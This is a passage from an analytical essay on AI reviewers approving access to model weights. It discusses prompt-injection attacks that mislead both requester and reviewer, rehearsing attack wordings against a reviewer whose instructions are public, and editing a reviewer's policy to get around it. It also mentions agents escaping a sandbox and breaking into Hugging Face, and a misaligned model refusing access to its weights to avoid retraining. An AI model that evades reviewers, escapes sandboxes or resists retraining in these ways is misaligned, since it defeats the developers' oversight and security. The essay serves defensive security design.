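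The testers alone missed 910 commands, the classifier alone missed 116, and the two together missed 110, so the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. They stopped about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some of the allowed commands looked harmless. Six is a small number, and approvers who read each request properly would catch more, but this experiment supports adding an AI check much better than it supports the idea that any human approver, however careless, will catch what the AI misses.

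### Text that fools both

An approver that reads the same text as the requester can be misled by the same malicious text. OpenAI's reviewer sees the output of the first agent's tools, so a malicious line in the error log could reach both the engineer's agent and the agent reviewing its request. The reviewer needs some of that output to judge whether the request makes sense.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with no reviewer and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on. The reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different attacks, and some of the successful ones may never have triggered a review.

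None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models with auto mode on. But attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode works as an approver. The test was also a competitor's evaluation of OpenAI's Auto-review, and OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards.

An attacker can also rehearse against an AI reviewer. The default instructions for OpenAI's reviewer are public, so someone with access to the same model could privately test a thousand wordings and submit the one that works most reliably. He can't practise on a human approver without making her suspicious. A developer can make rehearsal harder by keeping its reviewer's instructions private, but it is probably more effective to base the AI's decision, like a person's, on records that the requester can't edit.

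### Who is responsible for an AI's approval?

An employee who approves a request takes personal responsibility for that decision. If the request turns out to be a theft, investigators can ask her what she saw and why she agreed. An AI reviewer can log a written reason, which helps, but no one at the company made the decision.

The developer can name an owner for the AI reviewer, but she would have set its instructions weeks or months earlier, without seeing the request. For the purpose of responsibility, this amounts to blanket approval of every request that fits her instructions, with software applying it. Anthropic requires authorization at the time of the request, which rules out such blanket approval between people. The owner can fairly be held responsible for how often the reviewer fails in tests, but not for each approval.

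Instructions also create a new way around the control. In Codex, a company can replace part of the reviewer's policy with its own, and users can add a local policy if the company hasn't set one. Anyone who could edit the instructions of an AI that guards weights could make it approve their own requests, so the developer should treat an edit as a change to the access rules and require two people to approve it. The same applies to a new version of the underlying model, which may judge identical requests differently.

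AI reviewers do have one advantage over human approvers: a developer can test them far more. A company could not expect a person to keep reading thousands of fake requests over two weeks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions to see what auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

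### People who rely on the AI's verdict

A person who knows an AI has already checked a request may check it less carefully, as some nurses seem to do when they share a check. Whether this cancels the benefit of adding the AI depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a human approver working alone misses 20% of bad requests, and her misses are independent of the AI's.

| | Person stays attentive (misses 20%) | Person relaxes (misses 60%) |
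|---|---|---|
| AI misses 10% | 2% get through | 6% get through |
| AI misses 50% | 10% get through | 30% get through |

If the person relaxes because the AI seems authoritative, the pair still does well with the better AI, but with the worse one 30% of bad requests get through, more than without any AI check. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the AI's verdict until the person has decided, and by planting some fake bad requests that the AI deliberately approves.

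### Should an AI's approval count?

#### Only people

One answer is that an AI's approval should never count. The case for this rule is strongest for weights, because few people or agents need direct access if the developer has built good tools, and a company can have a person read a few dozen requests a day carefully. Requiring human approval also avoids relying on a model to guard against other models that may share its flaws.

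The wording of existing rules mostly fits this view. Anthropic's risk report refers to an employee, NIST to individuals, and the draft SL5 standard to vetted custodians. These documents may have been written without AI approvers in mind, so their wording is weak evidence that anyone considered the idea and rejected it. Anthropic is more explicit about coding agents, recommending that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves even with auto mode on.

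But a developer that ignored AI reviewers altogether would give up a check that caught 800 dangerous commands that people had approved. That loss is hard to justify when the developer could require the AI's approval in addition to human approval.

#### A veto for the AI

A developer can require a person's approval for every request and also let an AI veto requests. The AI then can't grant access by itself, even if it is a copy of the requesting agent and the two have conspired. As long as the person doesn't rely too heavily on the AI's review, the worst the AI can do to the security of the weights is miss something the company would have missed without it.

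OpenAI's monitoring has a similar division of labor, though it watches what agents do instead of approving their access. AI reviewers raise alerts, and people decide how to respond. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what it was looking for, so the system may be slower to spot an unfamiliar attack.

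A veto also gives the AI some power. It may refuse legitimate requests by mistake, and an attacker could plant text that makes it refuse all of them during an emergency. A misaligned model might have its own reason to refuse, such as when engineers request access to its weights to retrain it. In Codex, a user can ask the reviewer to reconsider a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. For weights, people need a way to overrule the AI that doesn't involve any model. Requiring two people to approve each override would keep it from becoming an easy way around the veto.

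This arrangement has the best balance of risks for direct access to weights, since a failure by the AI leaves the developer roughly where it is today. However, it doesn't reduce the workload, because people still have to read every request that the AI doesn't refuse.

#### Low-risk approvals by an AI alone

OpenAI has gone further with coding agents. *Running Codex safely* explains that, within the company, an AI reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, and even high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. Anthropic's auto mode likewise lets actions that a classifier labels safe run without asking anyone. Supporters can point out that people who face constant prompts approve nearly everything, so letting an AI handle the routine ones may free them to read the few that matter.

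For weights, the hard part is deciding which requests are low-risk. If the AI makes that decision too, an attacker only has to fool the AI to get a request both classified as low-risk and approved. People should list the low-risk actions in advance, and ordinary software should enforce the list. Many of these actions won't need a reviewer at all. For example, running a program that compares two checksums is equally safe whoever requests it, so a fixed rule can always allow it. OpenAI similarly advises its users to adjust the sandbox to fit common safe work before relying on the reviewer.

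An AI could approve a fairly narrow set of requests alone, those that are too varied for a fixed rule but can't do much harm if the AI is wrong. For example, it might decide which error logs an agent may read, as long as the logs can't contain pieces of the weights and a cap limits how much data leaves. It shouldn't be able to approve an interactive session on a weight server, a copy, an export or a change to the access rules alone, because a single wrong approval could lose the weights. Even low-risk requests need a limit on the total access granted for each task, because permissions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.
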